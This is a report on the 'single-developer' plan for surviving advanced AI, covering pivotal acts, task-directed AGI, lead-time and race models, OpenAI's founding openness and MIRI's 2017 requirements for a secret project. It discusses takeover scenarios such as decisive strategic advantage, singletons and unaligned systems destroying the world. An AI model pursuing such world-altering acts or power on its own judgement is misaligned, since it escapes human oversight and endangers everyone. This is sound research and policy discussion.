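# Secret control of advanced AI by one developer, and how public release ended it as a working assumption

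## Background: the single-developer plan and the terms used

The single-developer plan is a proposal for how humanity could survive the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. One careful developer builds the first AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The developer keeps the system secret, holds the only copy, and uses it to carry out one decisive task, after which nobody else can build an AI that destroys the world. People then have as long as they need to decide what to do with the technology. Secrecy matters because a second developer with the same system and less patience could cause the disaster while the first was still making its system safe.

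Researchers developed this line of thought from about 2000 onwards, long before OpenAI released a capable AI system, ChatGPT, to the general public in November 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave a compact version. MIRI (2017) argued that people who make irreversible decisions about the long-term future under time pressure will make them disastrously, so somebody has to end the immediate danger first and leave the larger questions for a calmer period. MIRI thought this was the most likely route to a good outcome but acknowledged that there were others.

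### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words and adds that such a system could do most economically valuable remote work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, reserving the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The lower standard is more useful for the single-project plan, since a system might be strong enough for one decisive piece of engineering and still be worse than people at something else.

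Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when it is very capable. In other contexts, the term can refer to the intentions of users or of society as a whole. This report uses the developers' intentions because the developers give the orders under the single-developer plan.

The plan requires much less than perfect agreement with human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a system that could do the decisive task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought even this was beyond the techniques then available.

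### What counts as a pivotal act

The decisive task is called a pivotal act, meaning an action that prevents anyone else from building a world-destroying AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", or destroy all the specialised chips on which developers train AI models. He does not recommend this, but chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power an adequate act would take.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference website about alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Much of the entry warns against stretching the term, because someone willing to argue for long enough can make almost any project seem "relevant" to the fate of the world. Its examples show which actions qualify and which don't.

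Suppose an AI can build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators use it to copy fifty researchers into a computer, where they think 10,000 times faster than before. Each calendar day then gives them about 27 years to work on alignment. This is a pivotal act by Arbital's definition, even though it saves nobody by itself and the researchers might still fail, because they are no longer racing the rest of the world at equal speed and have practically unlimited time to check their work. On Yudkowsky's narrower definition it looks more like a step toward a pivotal act, because after the researchers have had 10,000 years to think, a rival one year behind could still build whatever it wants.

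A mathematics oracle does not count. The one in Arbital's example only finds proofs of theorems that its operators chose in advance, within Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Because the operators do not trust the AI, a computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so they learn only that the theorem has a proof. Every other AGI project would carry on as before. The oracle might help alignment research by advancing mathematics, but mathematics has many other sources of progress.

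Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, fail in the same way. Both would be great achievements, but neither would help solve the alignment problem. Arbital's borderline cases include a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies.

The same Arbital entry argues that a company which builds a voice-operated assistant does nothing to stop somebody from building general AI later. This was a reply to people who expected the market to solve the problem, because consumers want voice-operated assistants and companies would build those instead of general AI. The entry compares the situation to a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad ones. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up, however many other cards come first. A card would be pivotal if it raised the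 share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent. Making the dealing one per cent faster or slower would not matter on this scale.

A popular product leaves the aces in the deck, but it could speed up the dealing by far more than one per cent if it brought in enough money and new competitors. Whether public chatbots did so is a factual question that the card analogy cannot settle.

Some alignment researchers dislike the whole concept. They expect AI safety to resemble nuclear plant safety, which usually comes from many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. Defenders reply that small improvements may never be enough to end the danger, and that a plan should specify how the danger ends.

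### Task-directed AGI

The plan calls for a task-directed AGI, a powerful system that carries out limited tasks for its operators. A "Sovereign", by contrast, pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. Each task must be one the system can finish with bounded effort. An AGI told to paint one car pink should do that and stop, rather than cover the universe in pink cars to get a higher score.

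Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe. The system can ask its users questions before and during the task. Its developers can limit its abilities to what the task requires, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one task is also probably easier than describing everything people value, although even "cure cancer" is hard to specify in a way that rules out killing the patients. Arbital suggests that these advantages might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

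The drawback of a task-directed AGI is moral hazard. It does whatever its operators ask, for as long as they have it, so the temptation to misuse it lasts just as long. With a Sovereign, the makers are tempted mainly while they are designing it. Anyone who favours the plan therefore has to care a great deal about who the operators are.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion below the entry. He argued that an AI that refers every medium-term or long-term decision to people will soon become impractical, and that one that predicts their answers could do the same work with little added risk. Yudkowsky answered that predicting people well enough is plausibly much harder than teaching a system to be cautious and to report the large effects it expects. If Christiano is right about the drawbacks of consulting people so often, a careful project's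 system would be slower than a careless rival's, and the project would need a longer head start.

### Four things a developer can control

A developer with sole control of an AI system controls its weights, the methods used to build it, access to the running system, and the knowledge that the capability exists. The developer can lose control of some of these without losing the others.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards.

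The methods are the code, training data, design ideas and lessons from failed attempts that a developer needs to make another such model. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, Yudkowsky distinguished between a leak of code and a leak of ideas. He wrote that someone with the code of an unfinished AGI could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world immediately. Someone with only the key ideas would still have to build a system, but might do it with a tenth of the labour. He was writing before large language models, and much of what he feared from stolen code now applies to stolen weights.

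Access means being able to give the running system work and get results back. In the single-project plan, only the operators have it. Competitors can benefit from knowing that a capability exists without stealing anything. A competitor that sees a working system can fund the same line of research with much less fear of wasting money.

A developer can give the public access to a model without releasing its weights or revealing much about how it was made. For example, a company might secretly train a model that writes good computer programs from descriptions in plain English, then open it to the public as a chatbot. A student abroad types a request and gets a working program back. The weights are still on the company's servers, and the student has learned little about how the company made them. But access has gone from a few employees to anyone with a browser, and within days every rival laboratory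 knows that such a model is possible. The company can end public access by closing the website, but its rivals will still know that such a model can be built.

Suppose the company now also posts the weights on the internet. The model becomes an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, because other people have copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The company also loses the ability to choose its users, monitor what they do or withdraw a faulty version. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. Some of the methods may still stay private, since most such releases leave out the training data and the training process.

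Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and that some safety research is impossible without them. They do not conclude that developers should withhold their weights. They also point out that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so misuse risk from frontier models, the most capable of the day, lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

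API access means using a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The customer's software connects to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). The developer can refuse customers, monitor for misuse and shut off the service.

The safety report by Bengio and colleagues defines distillation as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Anyone who can put enough questions to a model can attempt it, so if a developer sells access to its model, a competitor may copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining the weights.

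### Lead time and safety margin

Lead time is how long the first developer to reach a capability has it before another developer does. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expected five other actors to be capable of building world-destroying AI about two years after the leader, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. The Singapore document by Bengio and colleagues places open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

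Safety margin is the time and freedom of action that a developer can use for safety work without a rival overtaking it. In 2017, MIRI listed a long enough lead for safety work among its requirements for an adequate project. Yudkowsky expected such a project to spend at least a year with a system that could already destroy the world but was not yet safe enough to perform a pivotal act. On that estimate, a project with a fourteen-month lead has at most two months to spare. A project with a nine-month lead must either cut the safety work short or let someone else build an equally dangerous system before the work is finished.

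Freedom of action is part of the definition because a developer may have a lead but be unable to use it. A company eighteen months ahead of its competitors, with investors who want a product by spring, has much less than eighteen months to work on safety. Developers who are equally advanced could also gain time by agreeing to wait.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts plans for AI roughly by how much time political support would allow for safety work. He estimates ten years under strong international cooperation and one to three years if the US government secures the lead. A leading company with only its own head start would have two to nine months, while Yudkowsky thought the work would take at least a year.

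## Early arguments for one leading project, 2000–2016

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was the first organisation to plan on a single careful AI project, and it intended to run that project itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. At first they wanted to build it as soon as possible, because they assumed that a mind much more intelligent than a person's would also be more moral. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had given up this assumption, and the institute turned to the problem now called alignment. It took the name MIRI in 2013.

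The intention to build the system remained after the change of mind. In a video for the institute, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one, since somebody had to. In early 2013 he and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, agreed on a softer mission statement under which it would build such an AI only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary. Yudkowsky said MIRI did not have to do the work itself, as long as whoever did it showed what he considered a reasonable level of concern.

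For most of this period, the friendly AI was meant to be a Sovereign. The task-directed system at the centre of MIRI's 2017 plan replaced it only around the mid-2010s. This change made a lead more important, because developers now had to stay ahead after they could safely switch the system on, until they had used it to carry out the pivotal act.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and early participant in these discussions, argued against the plan as early as 2004. He thought a small team would run into safety problems that it could not recognise. Supporters of the plan believed that the first project to succeed would decide the outcome, because they expected AI to improve quickly.

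### How a few months could be enough

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) put the argument in military terms. They argued that the leader in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors, might be able to disarm a nuclear power safely. AI systems would invent so much in a few months that a rival only that far behind would be many generations of technology behind. A state could hardly gain such an advantage from any single new weapon. One that falls slightly behind in drone warfare, for example, can still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

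Shulman and Armstrong also described a use for the lead that comes close to a pivotal act. If the first advanced systems gave some states a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those states could enforce safety rules on everyone else and "go slow" from then on. But Shulman and Armstrong acknowledged that a national monopoly on such a technology might last forever, possibly under a totalitarian state.

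The premise can also be an argument against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that if superintelligence would bring military dominance, a race to build it makes both great-power war and loss of control over the AI more likely. They concluded that states should prefer cooperation, and that the main obstacle is a lack of trust.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the winning lead its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The term means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. A project with this advantage could suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom's singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, or a set of self-enforcing global rules.

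Whether one project gets this far depends on how its lead compares with the length of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it side by side. Bostrom also describes a case in between, in which the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to finish. At that point its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

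A simple growth equation in the book shows how strong this effect could be. In it, I is the system's capability and c is people's constant effort to improve it. After the crossover, the system adds its own effort, equal to I. Bostrom assumes that improvements get easier in proportion to I, so capability grows at the rate (c + I) × I. If people alone had been doubling the system's capability every 18 months, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable. A rival that reached the crossover six months later would by then have improved less than fourfold since its own crossover. Bostrom offered the equation only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier.

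For the length of the lead he turned to history. In six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, the second country followed the first after roughly these intervals:

| Technology | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 |
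| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | 60 |

The fission bomb figure matches Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, which dates the American monopoly from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The fusion bomb figure fits the Soviet two-stage weapon of 1955 better than the less advanced device of 1953.

The six leads averaged about 26 months, but three lasted three years or more and three lasted four months or less. Yudkowsky later thought that a careful project would need at least a year for safety work, so only the three longer leads would have been enough. Bostrom concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that they might or might not do so in a takeoff of medium length.

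Secrecy made some leads much longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, partly by making the export of silkworms punishable by death. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them. The cryptography case is probably a closer parallel to AI, since nobody needed a factory to use the ideas. Bostrom also expected an AI project to keep secrets better as the AI took over the work, because there would be fewer disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

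A long lead does not guarantee that the leader will use it to take over. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not take over the world. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, thought it plausibly could have. She added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to take over.

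### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2008, in blog posts later collected in a book. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, but he did not believe that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go from weaker than a single person to stronger than everyone else combined within weeks.

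Hanson based this on his view that a mind is good at many tasks because it contains many good parts, each suited to a particular kind of work. He concluded that a system better than the rest of the world at innovation would need better versions of thousands of parts, more than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. Brundage quotes him in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* as saying "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square.

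Better software might make it easier to write better software, but this did not change his mind, because it would help the project's competitors too. A project could keep its improvements to itself, but it would then lose the income from selling them, which it needs to grow.

*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* illustrates the disagreement with a company that acquires a potion that lets its employees work ten times faster. The company will take over the world unless somebody leaks the potion or sells it to a rival. Yudkowsky expected the company to keep the potion, and Hanson expected it to spread.

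In reply, Yudkowsky argued that the important quantity is the return on "cognitive reinvestment". A company that makes better steel has to sell it before it can expand. An AI that finds a better algorithm needs no customers, because it can immediately use the algorithm to look for the next one. If each round of improvement makes a larger one possible, a closed project could outgrow an open economy that starts out far bigger.

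But the growth required is enormous. The estimate in the reading group's discussion was roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity for a team with a billion-dollar budget, which would make its output worth ten trillion dollars. Paul Christiano called that a modest fraction of the world's total. One participant objected that a project could control the world without outproducing it, because commanding the world's armies might be enough. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose a fight with it. He thought a decisive advantage was plausible if capabilities jumped very quickly and took most people by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

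Hanson's objection is weaker against the single-project plan than against a forecast of world conquest, because a pivotal act takes much less than half the world's output. But the objection still raises a funding problem for the plan. If a project cannot get far enough ahead on its own money, it has to sell something, and its customers and competitors will then learn what it can do.

### A model of the race

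In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the first true AI would be very powerful, without addressing the speed of the takeoff. They asked how much safety a team would give up to build it first.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

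A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to skipping precautions. When µ = 2, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its skill by half the full range.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since it has nothing to gain from speed. When a team has rivals, the outcome depends on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in each case, meaning a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

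The simplest result comes when everybody's capability is public. Call the leader's advantage in capability over the second team Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying in second place is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as saying that s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader has no reason to be less careful than this, because it is winning anyway. If it were more careful, the second team would pass it. So the winner's safety is

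s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger and when its rivals mind losing less, which is measured by e. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead. Against a bitter enemy, with e = 1, it can take half of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If e = 0.5, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams take more risks. When teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level of precaution. Taking slightly fewer precautions then raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/µ, and each extra win is worth se to the team. But it also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance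 at s = µ/(en).

With µ = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, most of the damage comes from the number of teams. With two teams and public information, the average lead is 2/3, and in one race out of four the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions even against a bitter enemy. With five teams, the average lead falls to 1/3, and the leader is that far ahead in only one race in 32. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

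The paper presents the effect of information as more surprising. In every row of the table, teams that know more take greater risks. When skill counts for less, a race between five teams is already so dangerous that moving from private to public information hardly changes the risk. The change is much larger when skill counts for more. At µ = 10 and e = 1, five teams run a risk of about 0.5 per cent if they know only their own capabilities and 22 per cent if they know everyone's. This is because a reckless team can win with private information only if all the others are weak too, whereas with public information one can win whenever the two best teams are close in capability.

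"Information" here means only knowledge of how capable each team is. The number of teams stays fixed, so the model does not cover what happens when a public success brings new competitors into the field. The table gives some idea of how large that effect is. When capabilities are public, going from two bitter rivals to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent, far more than going from private to public information does with either number of teams.

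The model also assumes that all teams agree on how great the danger is. Shulman and Armstrong had warned in 2011 that the groups most optimistic or cavalier about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead. A careful project competing with teams that don't believe in the danger would need a longer lead than Δ/e suggests.

### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Shulman and Armstrong's earlier outline of a race model had included random noise in development times. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager restored this randomness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and found that it changes the conclusion about information.

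They considered two states, with capability and safety defined as before. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how "decisive" the race is. A state with a lead of 0.1 in the score wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, about 65 per cent at m = 6, and over 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the state with the better score always wins, and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

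Learning a rival's capability can lead states to compete less if they are far apart, or to cut corners to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the corner-cutting effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In their plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. As in the original model, ignorance of one's own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge of it.

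They illustrated this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented some of this buildup. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition by showing the American government that it was in a close race. The first American satellite followed four months later.

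These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but they are weak evidence for the point at which secrecy about AI capabilities becomes safer than openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model and acknowledged that m is hard to measure. Whether secrecy is safer depends on how decisive the race is, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. Openness about capabilities is dangerous if a small lead in AI wins everything, but it may well help if luck and many separate contributions decide the outcome.

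Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, since each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. To make the world safe, an AI developer in this position would have to be careful with its own system and also stop the developer trailing it, as the single-project plan proposes.

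In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, a longer lead can make disaster more likely when the rivals are bitter enemies. A state that is only moderately hostile and has fallen behind holds back from using an unsafe technology until it catches up.

### Openness and the founding of OpenAI

When investors and researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015, they rejected the idea that one careful group should keep advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk, one of the founders, said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". If everyone had it, he argued, no person or small group could use it to dominate the rest. The founders worried about what the winner would do with its power, a danger Shulman and Armstrong had also seen in a permanent monopoly.

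Bostrom (2016) examined this reasoning a few months later in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their AI research, and Bostrom thought a little more openness would probably do good in the near term. But he was concerned about the last stage before superintelligence. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them will be close to the leader.

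Close competition removes the option of pausing. Suppose developers can finish part of a control method only after the rest of the AI is fully working, and need six more months to do it. A team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each of ten teams independently had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one did.

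A close rival also prevents a developer from accepting a worse product in exchange for safety. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or lack some of its abilities. A developer with a large lead could accept these limits for a while, until somebody found a better method or the leading powers agreed to ban the unsafe version.

Bostrom accepted Musk's point that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. He doubted that a large number of AIs would keep each other under control. Early humans competed with one another, but that did not protect the other human species alive at the time. If developers all start from the same published code, their systems may also share a flaw and fail in the same way. Bostrom added that if a balance between many AIs were useful, a single developer might be better placed to create it, because it could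 make them equally strong.

He also thought openness might not spread power widely. If the last step to superintelligence is one clever idea added to published work, a small group could take that step and end up in control. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness would favour the governments and companies that are already rich.

This is a good reply to the claim that wide access makes AI safe. It is a weaker reply to the fear of a bad winner, because someone who expects the leading project to abuse its position may reasonably prefer a more dangerous race to a safe victory by the wrong people. Bostrom judged that the effect on politics would, overall, make extinction and similar disasters harder to prevent, largely because a world with many independent powers might be unable to stop any one of them from releasing a devastating weapon.

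Bostrom's paper contains better arguments for openness than Musk's. Developers can easily fool themselves about the safety of their own system, because they get much less objective feedback on its safety than on its abilities, and outsiders may notice what they have missed. Developers also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. In the race model, this means lower enmity, e. If openness halved both enmity and the leader's advantage, Δ, the winner's safety, Δ/e, would stay the same. Bostrom did not estimate how much openness would change either one.

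He therefore assessed each kind of openness separately. He thought that sharing safety techniques and stating one's goals were good on almost any view, but that publishing code and science made the race closer. Openness about capabilities would help governments and other outsiders prepare, although he noted that it made the race more dangerous in the 2013 model. He also warned that a habit of openness could be hard to break, so a developer that promised early on to share its work might end up sharing much more powerful systems later.

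## The sealed project as MIRI described it, 2017–2022

By 2017 MIRI had a detailed picture of the organisation that should build the first AGI, though it was not trying to do so itself. Two texts from the end of that year describe this organisation. MIRI (2017) summarised its strategic thinking in a December appeal for donations. Yudkowsky had written *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* a few weeks earlier, in reply to an AI researcher who asked what a good project would look like.

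The summary promised more detail about such projects, but MIRI did not publish Yudkowsky's memo until May 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the discussion below it that the staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. They released the memo almost unedited because they had become less sure of the best path and wanted franker public discussion.

### From a good future back to a minimal AGI

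MIRI reasoned backward from a good long-run outcome, asking at each step what would most likely have led to it, until it reached something people could do now. The good outcome would follow a calm period for making decisions, and somebody would have to end the immediate danger before that period could begin. MIRI expected this to take a powerful new technology. It thought AGI would probably arrive before any other invention that could end the danger, so the most likely way to get the technology in time was to have a task-directed AGI develop it. The AGI would only have to complete a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.

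MIRI called the system for these tasks a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with only the abilities the tasks require. At least two readers thought this meant an AGI with minimal safety work. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and keep its abilities to a minimum, because each extra ability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail. The note also corrected readers who thought MIRI planned to build the system itself.

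Bensinger later gave an example of how narrow the system might be. Its developers would get it to think only about a small volume of space, perhaps five cubic feet, and to build one specific machine there. They could shut it down more easily if something went wrong, because it would not be thinking about them or about itself. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that a system can do great damage to things it ignores. For example, it might release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon while building its machine. Bensinger said he had in mind a system only slightly better than people, possibly in Antarctica. He did not know what research would let developers control what a system thinks about in this way.

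The developers of a minimal aligned AGI would need a technological lead that gave them time for safety work, and they would also need to understand the system as they built it. They should be able to explain the purpose of all of its most advanced computation and check every assumption behind their belief that it was safe. MIRI compared this to the way a security specialist can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses.

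A project that lacked this understanding would need a much longer lead. MIRI expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after building them would require delays of several years, so a project with a two-year lead and the wrong kind of design would lose its lead before its system was safe. MIRI aimed its research at helping other developers choose a better kind of design. Nobody yet fully understands large neural networks, the kind of system that now leads the field, in this way.

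MIRI's ideal project had to be ahead of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. MIRI could hardly have been that project itself, since it spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to hire about ten more research staff over two years.

### The six requirements

Yudkowsky complained in the memo that a researcher who wanted to work on AGI for the common good had no project to join. He listed six requirements for a good project and graded ways of meeting them, mostly as "token", "improving", "adequate" or "excellent".

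Three of the requirements concern the project's lead and its protection. Closure is the project's ability to keep its code, methods and ideas within a trusted group. Operational security, or opsec, means protecting its secrets from theft, including by states. Resources include researchers, computing power and unpublished ideas as well as money.

| | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
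| Closure | Staff can decline to publish, at some personal cost | A group inside the project keeps its work secret, with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people see only what they need |
| Opsec | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Encryption and non-disclosure agreements keep amateurs out | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
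| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | It can reach an unusual goal at least a year before most of the field | It is two years ahead of everyone, and rivals have no obvious way to catch up |

For adequate operational security, a project would have to screen all its members as governments do for security clearances. It would have to run the AGI in a server room with guards inside and no connection to outside networks, not on computers rented from Amazon. But Yudkowsky thought that trying to get military-grade security would probably do more harm than good, because the organisations able to provide it were ones he did not trust to command an AGI.

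The memo's opening summary calls for a lead of a year or more, but its detailed grades call for two years. Two years fits the rest of the plan better, because a one-year lead would leave no time for the pivotal act after the safety work.

A careful project could not safely gain resources by merging with a larger, more open one. Yudkowsky pointed out that the combined project would be only as closed as its less careful half. The secretive group would be working inside an open organisation, in the same building as people nobody had screened.

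The other three requirements concern the people in charge:

- Trustworthy command means that every member of the board understands how dangerous the work is. The board also accepts that the technical leaders may prepare to erase the disks in case it suddenly decides to publish the AI.
- Commitment to the common good means, above all, that the project's members would avoid harming humanity before trying out their own ideas for improving it.
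- Alignment mindset means that the technical lead can invent deep new safety measures and has enough authority to insist on them. Everyone else expects alignment to be extremely hard.

Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest of the six to obtain, because people who lack it often can't tell who has it. He wrote that a project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, though he would not completely rule out one led by Paul Christiano. This is a serious weakness in a standard for other people's projects, because outsiders have no independent way to check whether two people from the same institute have the right judgement. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no instructions that worked without relying on particular people.

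A project has to meet all six requirements at once. If it had an even chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, its chance of meeting all six would be 1 in 64. In practice, meeting some requirements makes others easier to meet. For example, a board that understands the danger is more likely to accept secrecy.

Yudkowsky guessed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, could reach the "improving" level of resources if it started at once. A commenter called lc doubted it. The NSA does well at tasks where anyone can recognise success, such as finding a way into a brand of router, but lc thought its leaders could not tell real AI research from bluff. If lc is right, some of the organisations best at keeping secrets would be bad at building AGI.

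Yudkowsky and MIRI both said that no existing project met the standard. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had the best chance of gaining a sufficient lead. He believed that its co-founder Demis Hassabis had been trying to gain one until Elon Musk made openness fashionable and started an arms race. He wrote that "it might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind set up a closed group with adequate security, the right mindset and trustworthy command. He thought OpenAI was further behind but had significantly better safety research.

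He also described a single global project with far more computing power than anyone else and ten extra years for safety. He called it "unrealistic" and advised people not to try to create it, because they would only produce a more dangerous competitor.

### The argument from leakage

Yudkowsky demanded such strict secrecy because he expected AGI to be dangerous well before it was useful for a pivotal act. His argument has four premises:

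1. For at least a year, the project's system will be powerful enough to destroy the world but not safe enough to protect it.
2. Anyone who has the code during that year can remove the safety measures and destroy the world.
3. Anyone who has only the key ideas can build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour.
4. If several groups get hold of the code, at least one of them will go ahead.

He concluded that a public leak of the code would automatically end the world. He thought a leak to several governments or groups of commercial spies would very probably end it too, because they would fear each other and at least one would misjudge the danger.

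The memo does not derive the figure of one year. Yudkowsky presented it as part of the scenario he considered most likely, and the figure depends on alignment taking longer than the rest of the work. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, hoped alignment would come first. She thought researchers could work out how to align idealised algorithms before anyone knew how to build AGI, and then adapt the method to the real system. A project that did this could use its AGI soon after finishing it, so a thief would have much less time to do harm.

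Kosoy saw a difficulty with her proposal if AGI came from deep learning (the training of large neural networks), since researchers might not understand the networks well enough to apply the theory. The leading AI systems are now built this way, so a long gap between a dangerous system and a safe one is at least plausible.

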